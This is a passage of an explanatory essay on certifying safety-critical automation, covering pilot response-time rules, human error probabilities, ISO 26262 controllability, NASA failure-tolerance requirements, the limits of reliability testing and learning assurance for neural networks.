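In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the crashes. Once the FAA has issued certain related regulations, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires manufacturers of new airliners to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Manufacturers must base these assumptions on tests, analysis or other technical evidence, and take account of what human factors experts generally accept.

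The FAA began to examine assumptions about pilots' responses more closely. In 2022 it told Boeing that it couldn't finish some reviews of the smaller 737 MAX 7 because information was missing about how pilots were expected to respond to catastrophic hazards, according to Aviacionaldia's *FAA some documents to certify Boeing 737 MAX 7 are incomplete* (2022). The FAA's 2024 guidance on rule 25.1309 puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. If pilots may not respond in time, designers should consider what would happen next and which tasks or systems to change.

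Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. A working group of the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes, including those on response times. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists two later guides, one from December 2024 on predicting crew errors and one from December 2025 on choosing representative pilots for tests. The choice matters because a test pilot who expects a failure may respond much faster than an ordinary crew.

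The FAA certified the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that it was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act and that it has an improved angle-of-attack system. Because of the approval, US law requires approved safety enhancements on new 737 MAX aircraft from October 2027 and on those already flying by October 2029. The enhancements Ryan lists are a system to deal with wrong angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

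These changes make the crew's job easier and the assumptions about it more realistic. But the 2024 guidance still treats a credited response as certain to succeed, so the calculation leaves out the risk that the crew fails to recover.

### How errors fall as time increases

Nuclear engineers do estimate probabilities for human error. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the best-known method in 1983, in a handbook for the US nuclear regulator. Its basic estimates for how often a control room team will fail to diagnose a single abnormal event depend on the time available:

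| Time available for diagnosis | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Almost certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, each extra ten minutes makes human failure ten times less likely. A backup that holds a spacecraft steady for 20 minutes could therefore improve safety more than a better alarm would. These estimates rest largely on expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann put their uncertainty at a factor of ten or more in either direction. The estimates are also for trained teams in control rooms, so they are of little use for predicting how a driver will perform with ten seconds to react and little time for diagnosis.

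More time doesn't help much if the information is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the valve light misled the operators for over two hours, even though, according to the table, a team with that much time should fail less than once in 10,000 events.

Wen takes newer estimates from a database that the US nuclear regulator developed. The chance of error ranges from about 6% to 35% under time pressure and stress, from 3% to 28% with missing or unreliable information, and from 20% to 30% with mental fatigue. The ranges are wide because they cover many tasks and conditions.

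Wen applied such figures to a chemical plant vessel that separates gas from liquid. The plant uses conventional control systems, although Wen calls them AI. A standard method treats each layer of protection as independent and multiplies their chances of failure:

| Layer | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Normal control system | 1 in 100 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 1 in 10 |
| Automatic safety system | 1 in 100 |
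| Manual shutdown | 1 in 100 |
| All four | 1 in 10 million |

Wen then used a Bayesian network, a model in which one cause can affect several events. It gave an accident probability between about 8 and 110 in a million, roughly 80 to 1,100 times higher than simple multiplication gave. Some of that gap comes from different input figures rather than from shared causes. Still, simple multiplication gives a very low probability only because it assumes that an operator who has just missed an alarm is as likely as anyone else to shut the plant down correctly.

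### How many drivers can control the car

Carmakers credit the human in a more graded way. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, classifies each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and what share of people could avoid it, which is called controllability. The hazard then usually gets one of four safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest.

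Suppose a fault makes the steering motor pull a car towards oncoming traffic. The harm could be fatal, and cars spend much of their time on roads where it could happen. The required level then depends on the drivers:

| Drivers who can usually avoid the harm | Controllability class | Required integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | C1 | B |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | C |
| Less than 90% | C3 | D |

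If engineers limit the motor's force so that almost every driver can hold the car straight, the requirement falls from D to B. For random hardware faults, the target is then about one dangerous failure in 10 million hours instead of one in 100 million. The allowed failure rate rises tenfold, while the share of drivers who fail might fall fiftyfold, from 50% to 1%, so relaxing the target this much is cautious if the engineers are right about the drivers.

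The evidence that drivers can control a hazard can be weak. The standard accepts a test in which all of 20 drivers succeed as support for class C2, which requires that 90% of drivers can control the hazard. But if only 86% could, all 20 would still succeed about 5% of the time, so the test doesn't firmly establish the required 90%. Showing that 99% could do so would take a test of about 300 drivers with no failures. Because a test of that size is impractical, the standard lets engineers rely on expert judgement.

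Drivers who supervise automation may also do worse than drivers who are steering. In Volvo's test-track experiments, 72% of one group avoided the obstacle, which would put that hazard in class C3. ISO 26262 would not cover every such case, because it deals with malfunctions. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, as when a vision system classifies a barrier as open road.

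### How NASA combines rules and probabilities

NASA uses both probabilities and fixed design rules. Clause 4.2.2 of its standard for crewed spacecraft requires a design to meet limits on measures such as the probability of losing the crew, with a specified degree of certainty. NASA set the limit on that probability at 1 in 270 for commercial missions to the International Space Station. But NASA does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient proof of safety, because the calculation depends on uncertain assumptions.

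Clause 4.3.1 requires a spacecraft to survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event. Parts that can't practically have a backup, such as the main structure, need extra strength and strict quality control instead.

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a presentation on the history of these rules, shows that in 2003 NASA required spacecraft to survive any two failures without a death or permanent disability. NASA lowered the minimum to one failure in 2008, after working on the Ares rocket and the Orion capsule. Data on launch rockets showed that tolerating one failure instead of none greatly improved reliability, but tolerating a second added very little. This matches the example with three identical computers, although the presentation doesn't specify whether common causes were the reason.

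Extra backups also made Orion too heavy. Its engineers started again from a design that could tolerate one failure and added backups only where they could justify them. The most critical systems, including the flight electronics, ended up able to tolerate two failures.

According to the presentation, NASA keeps some fixed rules because nobody can validate an analysis based on reliability alone. A 1998 version of the rules required an escape system that would bring the crew back safely 99% of the time. NASA dropped the figure because later studies suggested it was probably unachievable and the conditions during an aborted launch were hard to quantify.

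Redundancy alone doesn't satisfy clause 4.3.1, because unanticipated conditions may cause identical backups to fail together. Dissimilar redundancy costs more and adds complexity, so NASA leaves the choice to the engineers and the officials who review their work.

Software raises this problem most sharply, since every copy contains the same mistakes. Clause 4.3.5 requires a way to limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously, and the right method depends on the phase of flight and how soon the harm would occur. Engineers on the two vehicles reached different conclusions:

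- The Ares team decided against separate backup software. The rocket's flight was short, and they judged the risk of a shared software failure too low to justify the cost.
- The Orion team chose a backup with different hardware and software for launch, re-entry and certain manoeuvres. It only had to keep the crew alive until the main software recovered.

The Orion team also planned for the crew to be able to breathe, communicate and control essential power without any computer, and to steer the capsule's roll by hand in an emergency re-entry. These tasks are simple and don't depend on the failed software, so it is more realistic to rely on a human for them than for flying the whole mission by hand.

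### Why testing cannot prove a very low error rate

Engineers can't show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours just by waiting for it not to happen. If failures occur at random with a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in N hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λN)

If the automation fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for N hours without a failure is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. A test of N hours without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/N per hour.

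A fleet would need to operate for three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. This would take 1,000 years for a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant change to the software could require restarting the test.

Cars have a less demanding target, but it is also hard to show that they meet it. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. Waymo's crash comparison covers 127 million driverless miles, which is too few to show this from deaths alone, even if there had been none. Less severe crashes are more common, so they can give useful evidence much sooner.

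Testing is more practical if it measures how often the automation makes a dangerous error separately from how often the operators fail to correct one. Showing that the automation makes fewer than one dangerous error in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of operation without one. A simulator can produce errors on demand, so a few hundred trials would give a reasonable estimate of how many the operators fail to correct.

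But a simulator, like the ones in Boeing's tests, shows only the errors its designers thought of, with the alerts they chose to include. It can't show how often a real error also corrupts the operator's information. To show that fewer than 1% of errors do so, engineers would need to observe about 300 real errors, none of which corrupted that information. At one error in 100,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours.

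The FAA relies heavily on development assurance for complex systems. Engineers document what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, rather than testing every possible state. They do this more rigorously when a failure would be more dangerous.

### Standards for learned systems

Development assurance works less well for learned systems. In conventional aircraft software, an engineer can trace a line of code back to a written requirement and test whether the code meets that requirement. A neural network's behaviour depends on perhaps millions of numbers set during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain".

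The European regulator EASA proposed an alternative called learning assurance, which it developed further in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers would roughly have to:

1. Define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, lighting and types of runway.
2. Show that the training and test data are accurate and cover those conditions.
3. Keep the test data separate from the training data, and estimate how well the results will carry over to new situations.
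4. Monitor the system in use, including for conditions outside the ones they defined.
5. Give the people who work with it explanations they can use in time.

The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint effort in 2019 to write similar standards. Their ARP6983 project covers how to develop and certify aircraft products that use machine learning, including how to manage data and verify a trained model.

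These methods can catch serious mistakes, such as training data with no pictures of snow, but they don't show that a network's error rate is close to one in a billion hours. If a network labels 100,000 independent test images without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or about one error an hour at ten images a second. Many such errors would be harmless, since the network may label the next image correctly, but it can also mislabel a strange object in every image until the vehicle reaches it.

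A learned system can still be part of a very safe vehicle if its errors alone can't cause an accident. For example, it could suggest a path, which a run-time assurance monitor would check using a different sensor. Engineers could then accept a higher error rate from the learned system, but they would need strong evidence that the monitor is reliable and independent of it.

### When fewer errors mean worse recovery

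Better automation reduces the first number in the basic relation, but it may increase the second. Operators who rarely see an error get less practice and have more reason to expect that the machine will cope. In a 2007 laboratory study, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people monitored a more reliable system less well. The accident rate then depends on which number changes more:

| Dangerous errors per hour | Unrecovered fraction | Accidents per million hours |
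|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.95% | 0.60 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.95% | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 30% | 0.30 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70% | 0.70 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 100% | 0.10 |

If automation errors become ten times rarer but the fraction that humans fail to recover from rises to 30%, accidents fall by half instead of by nine-tenths. If that fraction rises to 70%, the better automation causes more accidents than the old automation did. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how the fraction changes over such a wide range of error rates.

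The unrecovered fraction can't exceed 100%, so this effect has a limit. In the example, once errors are more than about 17 times rarer, accidents fall even if the operator never corrects one. Improving the automation is therefore worthwhile in the long run. The risk is greatest at intermediate reliability, when people stop paying attention but still have to correct errors.

Some Level 2 cars may be in that range. One vehicle tester estimated that Tesla's system might drive 1,000 miles before making an error. Suppose every error is dangerous, and 1 in 100 is fatal if the driver doesn't correct it. To match the death rate on US roads, drivers could miss only about one error in 800. That would be hard for someone who has watched the car drive correctly for 17 hours.

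Simulator training partly protects airline pilots from this effect, but car owners get no such training. A carmaker that makes its system's errors ten times rarer should remeasure how often drivers recover, because its earlier figure came from people who saw errors ten times as often.
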